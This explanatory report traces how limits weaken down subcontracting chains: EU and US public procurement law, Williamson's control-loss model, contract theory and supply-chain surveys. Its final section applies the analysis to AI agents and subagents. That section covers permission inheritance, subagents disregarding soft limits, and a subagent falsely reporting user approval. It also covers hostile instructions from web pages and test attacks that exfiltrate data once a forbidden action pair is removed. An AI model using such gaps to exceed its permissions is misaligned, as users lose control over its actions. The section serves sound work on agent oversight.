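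The Court also thought less restrictive measures were available. Under the directive, a public buyer can ask who the subcontractors are, check them for convictions and have unsuitable ones replaced. Italy argued that its own checks did not work. The Court answered that this was due to how Italy carried them out and did not make the cap less restrictive. That answer is legally fair, but it is less helpful to an official who has to award a contract next month using the existing checks.

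Italy had meanwhile raised the cap to 40%, according to The Legal 500's *Studio Legale VILDE*, but the new cap had the same defect because it was just as general. However, a JD Supra article on a later Italian case explains that earlier rulings may still allow a buyer to restrict subcontracting of a contract's main parts if the buyer could not check the subcontractors' abilities during the tender.

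In its judgment, the Court did not decide whether a country may limit the number of tiers. Spain's law, which also covers public works, has a better chance of passing the Court's test than Italy's cap did, because it leaves the prime contractor free to subcontract as much as it likes and lets someone who knows the site approve an extra tier. A court could still ask whether registration and shared liability would be enough without the limit.

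### Proposals for an EU limit

European trade unions want a directive that would limit subcontracting chains to two tiers. In 2025 and 2026 they came close to winning the European Parliament's support for some kind of limit. The Parliament's employment committee rejected amendments that would have set a two-tier limit, as the European Transport Workers' Federation reported with regret. The committee still wanted legislation and limits on chains, but the full Parliament dropped both, according to Paulic's *European Parliament calls for EU action against subcontracting abuses*. It adopted the weaker text on 12 February 2026 by 332 votes to 209, with 33 abstentions. The largest group, the centre-right EPP, split almost evenly.

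The European Parliament's adopted resolution, *Addressing subcontracting chains and the role of intermediaries* (2026), still makes much of the case for a limit. Long chains obscure who is accountable, make it hard for labour inspectors to establish who broke the law, and raise the risk of fraud and exploitation. The resolution adds that national limits and outright bans have increased the number of directly employed workers. Bans do this almost by definition, and the increase does not show whether those workers are safer or better paid. The resolution also cites Europol's finding that 86% of the most harmful criminal networks use legal businesses, which is a reason to check firms but not evidence about the length of chains.

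The resolution argues against a limit on the grounds that subcontracting gives projects specialist skills at reasonable cost, gives small firms work, and is not inherently a problem. It adds that restrictions could disrupt companies that compete internationally, and would be unnecessary in low-risk industries. Employers make similar arguments. BusinessEurope (2025), their main EU lobby, calls subcontracting a strategic lever for companies.

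The two sides disagree partly about whether liability can replace a limit on tiers. The resolution argues that a prime contractor who has to pay when anyone in the chain underpays workers has a reason to keep the chain short, even without a limit. Liability leaves room for an essential specialist at the fourth tier, but it works only if the workers complain and the prime contractor can pay. A numerical limit is easier for an inspector to check, but it also stops harmless subcontracts. Unions want both, and the resolution notes that the Norwegian town of Skien, working with unions and employers, strictly limits tiers and approves temporary labour in advance.

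The European Commission's April 2024 report on posted workers (those whose employer sends them to work temporarily in another EU country) endorsed both national limits on the number of subcontracting tiers and liability for the full chain, according to *Can the EU restrict subcontracting* (2025), a paper from the Swedish construction employers' association Byggföretagen. The European Parliament has asked the Commission to clarify how far national governments may go, because countries read the single market rules differently.

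The Parliament also wants main contractors to do "a defined part" of each contract themselves. If that meant a fixed percentage for every public contract, it would limit subcontracting in the same way as Italy's cap and conflict with *Vitali*. But the Court was interpreting a directive in that case, and legislators can replace directives. Jones Day reports that in September 2026 the Commission proposed a single procurement regulation to replace the EU's three core directives, so the legal basis for the judgment may change.

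The next decision will come with the Quality Jobs Act, a package of employment proposals from the Commission. According to *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026), workers' rights in subcontracting chains are one of the Act's five priority areas, but in August it was still uncertain whether each area would produce new measures. On 1 December, with the proposal still unpublished, 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters to demand limits on subcontracting and liability for the full chain, the building workers' federation EFBWW reported.

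### Wages and payment bonds on US public works

US federal law does not limit the number of subcontracting tiers on a public building site. Two statutes protect workers and firms further down the chain, but one covers more tiers than the other.

The Davis-Bacon Act of 1931 requires contractors on federal construction jobs worth more than $2,000 to pay site workers at least the locally prevailing wage, which the Department of Labor sets. Under the department's rules, each contractor must put the wage clauses into its subcontracts and require its subcontractors to do the same. The clauses therefore flow down through any number of tiers, but the prime contractor remains responsible for compliance at all of them. If a fourth-tier firm underpays its workers, the prime contractor owes them the difference, even if it has paid its own subcontractor in full.

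Every firm on the site must produce a weekly payroll with a signed statement that it is correct. The prime contractor is responsible for passing these to the government, which gives it some means of noticing underpayment. To cover unpaid wages, the government can withhold money due to the prime contractor, including under its other federal contracts. Courts generally do not let workers sue under the Act itself, but workers can complain to the Department of Labor.

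In 2023 the department tried to fix the main weakness of any flow-down clause by making the wage rules apply automatically to contracts that omitted them. A federal court in Texas blocked that provision in June 2024.

Protection for firms extends less far down the chain. An unpaid subcontractor can usually claim a lien on a private building, but not on a federal one. The Miller Act of 1935 therefore makes the prime contractor on larger federal jobs buy a payment bond, a promise by an insurer or similar company to pay certain unpaid firms and workers. The bond covers only those who have a contract with the prime contractor or with one of its direct subcontractors.

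The Supreme Court set the limit in two cases. In *Clifford F. MacEvoy Co. v. United States ex rel. Calvin Tomkins Co.* (1944), the prime contractor on a federal housing project had bought building materials from a dealer and paid for them. The dealer had not paid its own supplier, which claimed about $12,000 on the bond. The Court rejected the claim because the dealer only sold materials. It defined a subcontractor as someone who takes over a specific part of the original contract, and held that a supplier with no direct contract with the prime contractor can claim only if it dealt with a subcontractor. The Court reasoned that a prime contractor can demand security from the few subcontractors it hires, but cannot easily protect itself against debts to people it has never heard of.

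*J. W. Bateson Co. v. United States ex rel. Board of Trustees* (1978) concerned a hospital extension in Washington, D.C. Bateson, the prime contractor, hired a firm that hired another firm to install the sprinklers. The sprinkler firm failed to pay what it owed to its workers' union funds, and the funds claimed on Bateson's bond. The Court held that the sprinkler firm was not a "subcontractor" under the Act because it had no contract with Bateson, so its workers could not claim on the bond, although the firm itself could have.

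In *MacEvoy*, the Court thought it unfair to make a prime contractor pay distant debts it could not foresee. By contrast, the Davis-Bacon wage rules make it liable for unpaid wages even far down the chain, which gives it a reason to find out who is working on the site. The difference is easier to defend because wages are smaller than whole subcontracts, and payrolls show the prime contractor what each firm should be paying.

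### Four firms at a courthouse

Suppose a builder wins a federal contract to renovate a courthouse. It hires an electrical firm, which hires a cabling firm, which hires a trenching firm. All four work on the site. The table shows what recourse each firm has if the party that hired it doesn't pay.

| Who is unpaid | Who owes the money under a contract | Claim on the builder's bond? | Can Davis-Bacon make the builder pay? |
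|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical firm | Builder | Yes | No |
| Electrical firm's workers | Electrical firm | Yes, after notifying the builder | Yes |
| Cabling firm | Electrical firm | Yes, after notifying the builder | No |
| Cabling firm's workers | Cabling firm | No, as in *Bateson* | Yes |
| Trenching firm | Cabling firm | No | No |
| Trenching firm's workers | Trenching firm | No | Yes |

Claimants who have to notify the builder must do so in writing within 90 days of their last work on the job, and any claimant suing on the bond must file within a year of that work. A claim also depends on the role of the firm in the middle. If the electrical firm had only sold cable to the builder, the cabling firm below it in the chain would have had no claim, as in *MacEvoy*.

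Suppose the cabling firm goes bankrupt owing the trenching firm $60,000, and the trenching firm cannot pay its workers for their last 500 hours. It had promised them $45 an hour, and the prevailing wage is $40. The builder must pay the workers $20,000. They can claim the other $2,500 only from the trenching firm, because Davis-Bacon guarantees only the prevailing wage. The trenching firm can claim its $60,000 only in the cabling firm's bankruptcy, even if the builder and the electrical firm are solvent.

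The builder can try to recover the $20,000 from the electrical firm if their subcontract makes the electrical firm responsible for underpayment further down the chain. The builder could also have forbidden the electrical firm to let work pass below the second tier, which would have kept the trenching firm off the site or made the electrical firm hire it directly. If hired directly, the trenching firm could have claimed its $60,000 on the bond.

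## Why oversight weakens further down the chain

A builder on an American federal project can learn something from weekly payrolls about firms it never hired. Most principals know less about their lower tiers. The table compares the seven cases.

| Case | How limits passed down | Who could inspect | Who paid | How a breach came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence cybersecurity clause | Firms copy the clause word for word into subcontracts that involve covered information | Government assessors, at any tier | The accused supplier, in a settlement | A former employee sued |
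| GSA's language model clause | The contractor passes it to firms that do AI work on government data | The government tests the model; the contractor collects suppliers' statements | The prime contractor would answer for a breach | The contractor must report within 72 hours |
| F-35 magnet | A clause that covers subcontracts; nobody has said how far it travelled | The department, mainly by reviewing the prime contractor | Lockheed held finished jets for 38 days, then got a waiver | A lower-tier supplier spoke up after 19 years |
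| EU rule on banks' subcontractors | The bank's contract lists subjects that subcontracts must cover | The bank and its supervisor, if the subcontract lets them | The bank answers to its supervisor | Suppliers' notices and the bank's register |
| Raphaels and TSB | Through the direct supplier, whose own subcontracts did not always match | The banks, which rarely looked past the direct supplier | Both banks and one TSB executive | Customers lost the use of cards and accounts |
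| Grenfell Tower | A blanket clause to the cladding firm, and often nothing in writing below it | Rydon, Harley and the council's building control | Residents bore the harm; no criminal charges so far | The fire |
| Spain's limit on tiers | A statute binds every firm on the site | Labour inspectors, using the site's subcontracting book | The offending subcontractor and the prime contractor, jointly | An inspector compares the site with the book |

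The rows for GSA, the EU and Spain describe rules. The other four describe breaches that the principal's own inspections did not find. This is partly a selection effect, since faults that inspectors catch early rarely lead to public inquiries. But in the F-35 programme, the one problem officials found themselves, the Chinese-owned robots, was in the prime contractor's own plant.

In all the cases, the firm at the top also stayed responsible for work it handed on, but the consequences differed. The British banks paid fines for their suppliers' failures, while Lockheed waited for a waiver and then delivered its aircraft.

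At Grenfell and Raphaels, limits reached further down the chain than checks did. The building regulations applied to the whole of Grenfell's outer wall without anyone copying them into a subcontract, and Raphaels had a written limit on how long its card processor could take to recover. In both cases, nobody made sure that the firms doing the work could meet the rule.

### Williamson's model of control loss

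An instruction can weaken on its way down even if everyone means well. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), by the economist Oliver Williamson, models this loss in asking why firms do not grow without limit. The paper draws on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed on a story or a drawing one after another, each working only from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few repetitions, and a drawing of an owl became a cat after eighteen people redrew it in turn. People often believed they had passed on everything important.

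Williamson expected the same to happen to orders going down a firm and to information coming back up. He wrote *a* for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If *a* is the same at every level, the fraction of the original intentions carried out is *a* × *a* after two hand-overs and *aⁿ* after *n*, and the rest is control loss.

| Hand-overs | *a* = 0.9 | *a* = 0.99 |
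|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

(Williamson counts the top of the firm as a level, so his own formula for *n* levels is *aⁿ⁻¹*. Five hand-overs make six levels.)

Small differences in how much of the original intention survives each hand-over become large ones further down the chain. If each hand-over preserves 90% of the intention, less than half remains after seven. At 99%, it takes 69 hand-overs to fall below half.

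Firms accept some loss because each new level multiplies the workforce. If every manager has five subordinates, a firm with four levels has 125 production workers and, at *a* = 0.9, gets the output of about 91 fully effective ones. A fifth level raises this to 625 workers with the output of about 410, so output per worker falls from 0.73 to 0.66. The firm also has to pay another layer of managers, at higher wages. Eventually another level costs more than it brings in. A principal that hires through a chain makes a similar trade, gaining specialists it could not manage itself and losing some control over them.

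### What Williamson assumed

Williamson gave every hand-over the same *a*, but real hand-overs differ. Four at 0.99 followed by one at 0.5 leave 0.48, less than the 0.59 left by five at 0.9. The weakest hand-over can also be near the top, as at Grenfell, where Rydon never assessed the design it had taken over.

He also treated intentions as a quantity, so a subordinate could carry out nine-tenths of them. That works for a production target, but a ban on Chinese alloys is either kept or broken. For a ban, it makes more sense to read *a* as the chance that the rule survives one hand-over.

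Another assumption is that lower levels never recover what higher levels lost. The economists Marris and Mueller objected to this in 1980, arguing that monitoring could correct errors and that errors add up linearly instead of compounding. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, reject both points, replying that a further hand-over can only garble what had arrived correctly and that no copy can be more accurate than its original.

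Whether losses add or compound matters little when they are small. Five losses of 1% come to 5% if they add and 4.9% if they compound, but at 10% each, the totals are 50% and 41%. The reply about copies is right for Bartlett's drawings, where each person saw only the previous version, but it is weaker where people lower down can look up the original. A machine shop that receives a garbled cybersecurity clause can find the correct text in the published regulation if it has some reason to look.

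Williamson's model is also static. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn let the quality of communication change over time and ran a simulation. They concluded that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that the people at the top know too little even to diagnose what is wrong. Because the result comes from a simulated equation rather than records of real firms, it shows what could follow from their assumptions but not how long it would take.

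### Instructing and checking each level directly

If the principal instructs every level itself, each instruction crosses one hand-over. With *a* at 0.9, the fifth firm down then receives 0.9 of what the principal wanted instead of 0.59. Spain's law and England's duties for named building roles work roughly like this, because the firm at the bottom can read them without relying on the firm above. But instructing every level takes up the principal's attention, and a principal usually hires a prime contractor because it has too little of it.

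Direct checks also help. If the principal checks every hand-over and each check finds and repairs a share *c* of what was lost there, each hand-over keeps *a* + *c*(1 − *a*) instead of *a*. When *a* is 0.9, checks that repair half of the loss raise the share kept at each hand-over to 0.95, which leaves 0.77 after five hand-overs. Checks that repair nine-tenths of the loss raise the share to 0.99, which leaves 0.95 after five.

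A single check on the finished work would do about as well if it repaired half of the total loss, leaving 0.80. But the check can repair only losses that are visible in the finished work, and the magnet in the F-35 passed every inspection because it worked.

The timing of checks may matter as much as their number. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that loss of control does not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when they are being watched. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn consider the argument refuted, but Mookherjee takes it more seriously in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (2006), a survey of economic theory on delegation. He notes that economists who modelled supervision found it harder than Williamson had imagined to explain why large firms become inefficient.

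Contact between firms on the same tier may also reduce the loss of control. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* derives this from a mathematical theory of social influence, using the management writer Henri Fayol's term for links between colleagues of equal rank. The benefit depends on superiors keeping their influence over immediate subordinates while those subordinates also influence one another. At Grenfell, where this condition wasn't met, Harley dealt directly with the architect, Studio E, and took its specification as proof that somebody had approved the materials.

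### Causes beyond misunderstanding

The loss Williamson described would occur even if everyone in the chain shared the principal's goals, and he expected it to be worse if they did not. In a chain of separate firms, each firm also has its own profits, secrets and legal position to protect.

A principal's response to a subcontractor's breach is weaker because the two lack privity, meaning a direct contract. A principal that discovers a fault two tiers down must usually persuade the prime contractor to act, and the prime contractor must persuade the firm below it. Each may prefer to keep a supplier it needs. The lack of a contract can also prevent subcontractors from resolving problems directly with the principal. For example, the Pentagon refused waiver requests from subcontractors that had found banned metal in their own products because it had no contract with them.

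Confidentiality hides the lower tiers even from a principal that wants to see them. A supplier has reason to keep its own suppliers secret, because a customer that knew them could buy from them directly or learn the supplier's markup. Lockheed discussed the magnet publicly without naming the firms below Honeywell. Requiring lower-tier firms to report directly to the principal, as the defence cybersecurity clause does, avoids part of this problem.

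Many firms lower down also have little to lose. Suppose a firm is worth $200,000, a breach carries a $2 million penalty, and the chance of discovery is one in ten. The firm cannot lose more than it has, so a breach costs it $20,000 on average, rather than the $200,000 it would cost a firm that could pay in full. If compliance costs $50,000, the firm saves money by ignoring the rule, and doubling the penalty would not change that. Certification for defence work can cost far more than $50,000, which gives a small machine shop a reason to overstate its score. But a small firm with one large customer may fear losing that customer more than any fine.

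Audits are less reliable when the firm under audit chooses and pays the auditor, because a lenient auditor is easier to work with and may win the next job. Defence suppliers hire their own certification assessors, and Rydon paid building control a fee and treated it as a resource. Accreditation of assessors is meant to limit the problem. An auditor paid by the firm can still report accurately, but who receives the result can matter as much as who pays for it. A consultant hired by MORSECORP found that the company's security score was far too high, but the finding went to MORSECORP, which was slow to correct the score.

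Each firm also has a reason to report less than it knows. Bad news can stop production or delay a payment, and may reveal the firm's own mistakes. If each firm passes on nine-tenths of the bad news it receives, the principal receives 59% of it after five hand-overs, the same calculation as for instructions. Sabis kept its subcontractors' reservations out of its letter to TSB, and TSB's board then saw only a paragraph.

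Firms may also withhold information together. Mookherjee describes a model by Baliga and Sjöström in which two workers jointly produce something for a principal, and the second can see whether the first is shirking. If the principal pays the second worker to report this, the first can bribe the second to keep quiet. A prime contractor and its subcontractor can be in the same position, since both may lose the job if the principal learns of a fault. In the F-35 case, however, the suppliers reported the magnet themselves.

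### When delegation need lose nothing

*Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts* (Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1995), a contract theory paper, seems to contradict all this. It showed that a principal can sometimes let its prime contractor hire a subcontractor and do exactly as well as if it had contracted with both.

In the usual model, two suppliers contribute to one product, and each knows its own costs while the principal does not. Each supplier can therefore charge somewhat more than its true cost, so the principal pays extra even when it deals with both directly. The question is whether the principal pays even more when the suppliers are arranged in a chain.

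The prime contractor can gain by keeping too much of the work for itself, even when the subcontractor would do it more cheaply. It can also profit from knowing what the subcontractor charges when the principal does not. If a subcontractor whose costs are $100 charges $110, and the prime contractor adds another 10%, the principal pays $121.

Both problems disappear under three conditions, as Mookherjee sets them out:

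1. The principal can observe either how much the prime contractor produces itself or what it pays the subcontractor.
2. The principal signs with the prime contractor before the prime contractor negotiates or communicates with the subcontractor.
3. The prime contractor is indifferent to risk and able to bear a loss.

A principal that can observe the work going to the subcontractor can pay a bonus for it, which cancels the prime contractor's temptation to keep the work. Signing early lets the principal charge in advance for the profit that the prime contractor expects to make from its private knowledge. The prime contractor must then be willing and able to take a loss if the subcontractor turns out to be expensive. McAfee and McMillan found that a go-between that cannot be made to bear losses keeps this profit, so the principal pays more.

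All three conditions are generally necessary. But the principal does not need to observe anything when the two suppliers' contributions work only in fixed proportions, such as one frame for each pane of glass, because the prime contractor then cannot shift work to itself.

The result also extends to longer chains. *Incentives and Coordination in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 2001) studies hierarchies with many layers and several branches. Contracts pass down the hierarchy, then cost reports pass up, with each manager adding up those from below, and finally production targets pass down. If the hierarchy also follows the way the product divides into parts, the principal does as well as it would by dealing with everyone directly. In Williamson's notation, *a* is 1, so the product across layers stays 1 however many there are.

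None of the seven cases clearly meets the conditions down a whole chain. Defence contracts priced on cost come closest. Government auditors can examine the contractor's records, and a contractor that needs consent for a subcontract must state the subcontract's price. Lockheed could also absorb a large loss. But the conditions have to hold for every firm that hires another, and a small supplier several tiers down could not absorb such a loss.

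At Grenfell, Rydon's winning bid relied on a discount that its subcontractor Harley had already offered, so the contracting was in the wrong order from the start. A bank that buys payment software has the same problem if the software firm chose its cloud host years earlier. On American public works, the government can use payrolls to check wages at every tier, but builders usually collect subcontractors' prices before they bid. A bankrupt firm, like the one in the courthouse example, also cannot bear losses.

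The theory is also about price and quantity, so it can help a principal avoid overpaying for a part but does little to help them detect a forbidden alloy in a correctly priced one. It assumes that messages are free and accurate, which excludes the garbled messages that Williamson started from. His model mainly describes misunderstanding, while contract theory describes self-interest, so a principal may solve one problem and still have the other.

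If suppliers collude, a prime contractor can fraudulently exaggerate how much work it subcontracted and share the resulting bonus with the subcontractor. Economists disagree about how much the principal then loses by delegating. Baliga and Sjöström found that delegation is often the principal's best choice. Mookherjee and Tsumagari found that delegating to one supplier is always worse for the principal than contracting with both. In their model, a direct offer from the principal gives the subcontractor an alternative, so the prime contractor has to offer it better terms and more work. Mookherjee suggests that the different results may depend on whether the work can be divided into smaller amounts, or on whether the principal's problem is hidden effort or hidden costs.

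Delegation can work better than direct control when communication is limited. A prime contractor knows its own costs in more detail than it can report, and it can use that knowledge when dividing the work. Melumad and colleagues (1992) found that this advantage outweighs the loss of control if their three conditions hold and costs take a certain mathematical form. When the conditions fail, direct control can be better.

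Mookherjee cites a study of car dealerships in Spain by Arruñada, Garicano and Vázquez, which found that manufacturers let dealers set prices and run their own advertising. Most manufacturers kept the right to audit the dealers' accounts, and every contract let them end the arrangement if a dealer broke certain duties. But these dealers were only one step from the manufacturer and had contracts directly with it.

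### How far down companies can see

Recent surveys suggest that few buyers know much about their supply chain beyond that first step. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the UK's technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office, covered a representative sample of UK organisations between August and December 2025. It found that 15% of businesses had reviewed the cyber security risks from their immediate suppliers and 6% had reviewed those from their wider supply chain. Among charities, the figures were 9% and 4%.

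Large businesses were more likely to have reviewed their immediate suppliers (48%) than medium-sized (30%), small (22%) or micro businesses (12%). Firms lower down a chain are often small, so each hand-over may pass the task of checking to a firm less likely to do it. However, the survey asked only about formal reviews of cyber risk, and a business may know its suppliers well without having reviewed them.

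Large companies report better visibility. McKinsey's *Supply chain risk pulse 2025* (2025) surveyed supply chain leaders at 100 companies. Ninety-five per cent could see the risks at their first-tier suppliers, but only 42% of those, about 40 companies, could see risks at the second tier or beyond. More of them (58%) had mapped their second-tier suppliers, though fewer than half of those had regular direct contact with them. Some respondents blamed first-tier suppliers that were reluctant to put them in touch, which is the confidentiality problem again. Others lacked staff or suitable technology, or had senior managers who did not see it as a priority.

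The share of companies with visibility into their second-tier suppliers rose by 22 percentage points in a year, after several years of decline. McKinsey thinks tariffs may explain the rise, because companies had to show where their components and materials came from. If so, a legal duty to prove origin improved visibility more than years of advice about risk. But the sample had only 100 companies, so a few dozen changed answers could account for most of the increase.

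A third survey, covering 2,805 organisations in construction, energy, manufacturing, transport and the public sector, found much less visibility. Only 6% claimed full visibility of their second- and third-tier suppliers, and nearly half had little or none beyond their immediate suppliers, according to the trade site Cargo Insights. Achilles, which ran the survey, sells supply chain risk management and so benefits from results that make the problem look serious.

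The surveys asked different questions, so their figures do not conflict. A company that can see only some second-tier risks counts towards McKinsey's 42% but not Achilles' 6%. If every business in the British survey that reviewed its wider supply chain also reviewed its immediate suppliers, then four in ten of those that reviewed immediate suppliers also reviewed the wider chain. That is close to McKinsey's 42%, although the samples were very different.

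All three surveys also rely on what companies believe about themselves. The chief executive whom LaPlante described probably had ten times as many suppliers as he thought, so he would presumably have given a survey far too low a number.

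## How limits pass from an AI agent to its subagents

A company can see much more of its AI subagents than Lockheed could see of the firms below Honeywell, because the software that runs them can record every instruction and action. But the principal's limits still have to reach each subagent, and the subagent has to follow them.

### What a subagent receives

In Claude Code, the main agent is the orchestrator. According to Anthropic's documentation, it decides whether to delegate by comparing the user's request with short descriptions of the available subagents. A user can ask for a particular subagent by name, but the orchestrator still writes the brief.

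A limit that the user types into the conversation reaches an ordinary subagent only if the agent repeats it in the brief. Claude Code keeps a project's standing instructions in files named CLAUDE.md. Most subagents load these files themselves, so limits written there reach them even if the brief omits them, much as Spain's law binds every firm on a building site whatever its subcontract says.

The built-in subagents for exploring code and planning skip the files to save time and money. Anthropic reasons that the orchestrator still has the rules when it reads the results. That works for a rule about the finished product, such as a coding style, but not for a rule about how the subagent works, such as a folder it must not open. Anthropic tells users who ask for a delegation to restate any rule that must reach the subagent.

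One kind of subagent, a fork, starts with a copy of the whole conversation, including the user's limits. But it also receives exactly the same tools as its parent, so forking adds no new limits.

An ordinary subagent inherits most of the orchestrator's tools. Claude Code withholds a few, including the tool for asking the user a question, so a subagent that is unsure about a limit must guess or raise the question with the orchestrator. Its permission requests still reach the user. The user can remove more tools, but the subagent may still be able to do the same things in other ways. Anthropic's example of a code reviewer has no file-editing tools, but it can still change files by running shell commands.

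Claude Code's permission modes determine which actions need the user's approval, and a subagent's mode is not always stricter than the main conversation's. If the main conversation runs in one of the more permissive modes, its subagents do too, even if their definitions specify a stricter one. If the main conversation runs in the default mode, a subagent's definition can give it a more permissive mode, except the one that bypasses permission checks. When a background subagent asks for permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant also applies to the main conversation.

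The limit of three layers of subagents is a default that users can now change. Anthropic first set it at five, according to the newsletter post *Claude Code and Agent SDK Subagents*, by rickhigh. At the bottom layer, Claude Code withholds the tool for starting ordinary subagents, so the limit does not depend on agents obeying it. A user can also list the kinds of subagent that a main agent may start, but Claude Code ignores such a list in a subagent's definition. Similarly, the US government's consent to subcontracts normally stops at the first tier.

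OpenClaw, another agent product, also removes these tools at its depth limit. By default it lets each agent have up to five active subagents, so an orchestrator with three layers of subagents below it could have 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 in total. Claude Code normally refuses to start another subagent once 20 are running in the session.

When a subagent finishes, the orchestrator receives its final report rather than the full record of its work. Claude Code adds a header stating that any approval the report mentions carries no authority from the user, so a subagent cannot create a permission by writing that the user has agreed. The header is only text for the orchestrator to read, but any action that follows still has to pass the session's permission checks. Claude Code also keeps a transcript of each subagent's work, for 30 days by default. A user who doubts a report can read the transcript but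 has to think to look, just as TSB's board would have had to ask for the four confirmations.

### Keeping or narrowing permissions at each step

Computer security has a stricter rule for hand-overs, called attenuation: each one may keep or narrow permissions but never widen them. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, expresses the rule as a formula. An agent's scope *S* has four parts:

- *R*, the resources it may use, such as files or accounts;
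- *A*, the types of action it may take;
- *D*, the classes of data it may handle;
- *X*, the pairs of actions that nobody may combine in one session.

Two scopes combine like this:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

A subagent's scope combines its parent's scope with the scope of its role. It contains only the resources, actions and data that appear in both, but all the prohibitions that appear in either. Software outside the model does the calculation, so neither agent can alter it.

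Suppose an orchestrator may read and edit a company's invoices and contracts. It starts a bookkeeping subagent, whose role covers reading, editing and paying invoices. The subagent may read and edit invoices. It may not pay them, because the orchestrator may not, and it may not open contracts, because its role does not cover them.

The forbidden pairs are actions that are harmless separately but can do harm together. An agent that may read confidential files and send email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's software keeps a history of the session and refuses whichever action would complete a forbidden pair. The history covers the whole chain, so one subagent cannot read a file and have another send it.

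Claude Code does not follow this formula. A subagent's definition can connect it to outside services that the main agent cannot reach. Whoever writes the definition grants this extra access, so it does no harm to a user who wrote and understood the definition. A user who relies on a colleague's definition may not know about the access, although Claude Code requires the user to trust the project's folder before it connects a new service defined there.

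A drawback of strict attenuation is that the orchestrator must hold every permission that any subagent will need, since it cannot pass on what it lacks. A manager that may only read files, for example, could not start a coder that may edit them. The most powerful agent in the chain is then the one that reads all the subagents' reports, which may include hostile instructions that a subagent picked up from a web page.

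### Six ceilings, and budgets that must add up

Muruaga also gives each session a budget with six ceilings: how many times agents may pass the task on, how much total damage they may risk, how many irreversible effects they may cause, how sensitive the data may be, how far they may combine actions across domains, and how much they may spend on computing. Agents cannot negotiate the ceilings, which can only fall as the task moves down the chain.

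The damage ceiling uses a score from 0 to 1 for each resource, which Muruaga calls the resource's blast radius. Whatever a parent has already used also counts against its subagent's ceiling. If the ceiling is 1 and the parent has used 0.4, the subagent can reach only resources that score 0.6 or less. Muruaga proves that a subagent can therefore never reach more resources than its parent can. It may be able to reach just as many, so an agent at the end of a long chain may be as dangerous as one near the top.

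The proof follows a single line of delegation and doesn't settle how much several subagents of one parent may use in total. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) covers this for resources such as money, time and tokens, the pieces of text by which AI companies usually charge. The budgets an agent gives its subagents must add up to no more than its own. An orchestrator with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 in reserve and give three subagents 30,000 each. If one finishes after using 20,000, its remaining 10,000 go back into a shared pool.

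Ye and Tan begin with a team that needed such a rule. In late 2025, two of the team's four research agents got stuck in a loop, asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill was $47,000.

An orchestrator can divide a spending limit among its subagents, but every subagent needs any prohibition in full. If only two of three subagents receive a budget, the limit still holds as long as the third has nothing to spend. But if the user has banned a data source, a single subagent that isn't told about the ban can break it.

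### Limits in software and limits in the brief

Ye and Tan call a limit "soft" if it depends on the agent reading and following it, and "hard" if a separate program stops the agent. Muruaga's example of a soft limit is the instruction "always ask before deleting", which a model can ignore or an attacker can override. Claude Code offers both kinds:

| How the user sets the limit | If the orchestrator leaves it out of the brief | If the subagent disregards it |
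|---|---|---|
| Types it into the conversation | An ordinary subagent never learns of it | Nothing in the software stops the breach |
| Writes it in a CLAUDE.md file | Most subagents still load it | Nothing in the software stops the breach |
| Removes a tool from the subagent's list | The limit still applies | The subagent cannot use the tool, but another tool may do the same job |
| Blocks certain commands in the settings | The limit still applies | Claude Code refuses the command |
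| Adds a script that checks each command first | The limit still applies | The script blocks whatever it recognises |

Anthropic's documentation describes a subagent that searches a database and is limited by both its instructions and a script. The instructions tell it to refuse requests to change the data, and the script blocks any changes it attempts anyway.

Hard limits work only if a program can recognise a breach. A program can easily check whether a command deletes a file or a payment exceeds $500. The Abu Dhabi architect's requirement that the glass be a consistent green would have been harder to check with software. For limits on the quality or purpose of the work, a brief and a later inspection may be the only controls available.

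An agent can exceed even a hard token limit, because the software that enforces it gets the token count only after the model has answered. The software can block the next call but can't cut short one that goes over the limit. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the software halted it.

Permissions can also go out of date. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a subagent may carry on after its parent has changed the plan, and that a message may still be waiting to go out after its approval has ended. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes attaching conditions to each delegation, which is closer to a contract term. For example, a delegation might expire after ten seconds or apply only on secure hardware. The software checks these conditions when the agent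 asks for access.

### What the tests covered

Muruaga reports 3,154 test cases, but only 99 involve chains of delegation, which are two to eight hand-overs long. The software gave the expected answer in all 99. Because Muruaga created both the software and the scenarios, these results show that the software applies its rules correctly, but they don't show whether the rules suit real work.

Most of the other cases test defences against an attacker. In one set of 609, the test inserted a harmful action into the agent's work, as if someone had taken control of the model. Protection cut the success rate of attempts to send out data or money from 75–100%, depending on the setting, to zero. For destructive actions, such as deleting files, the rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and for manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%.

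These results depend on somebody listing the right forbidden pairs. In another set of 544 data-theft attacks, the complete list stopped every one, but 39.9% succeeded when Muruaga removed a single pair. Specific flow-down clauses have the same weakness. The software also does not examine the details of a permitted action, so an agent that may pay invoices could still pay the wrong person. It let through 60.4% of the attacks in a set aimed at direct harm, because each needed only one permitted action.

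The protection also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed. Across 949 cases, that share fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when the software refused them outright. An organization that loses this much work may be tempted to loosen the rules.

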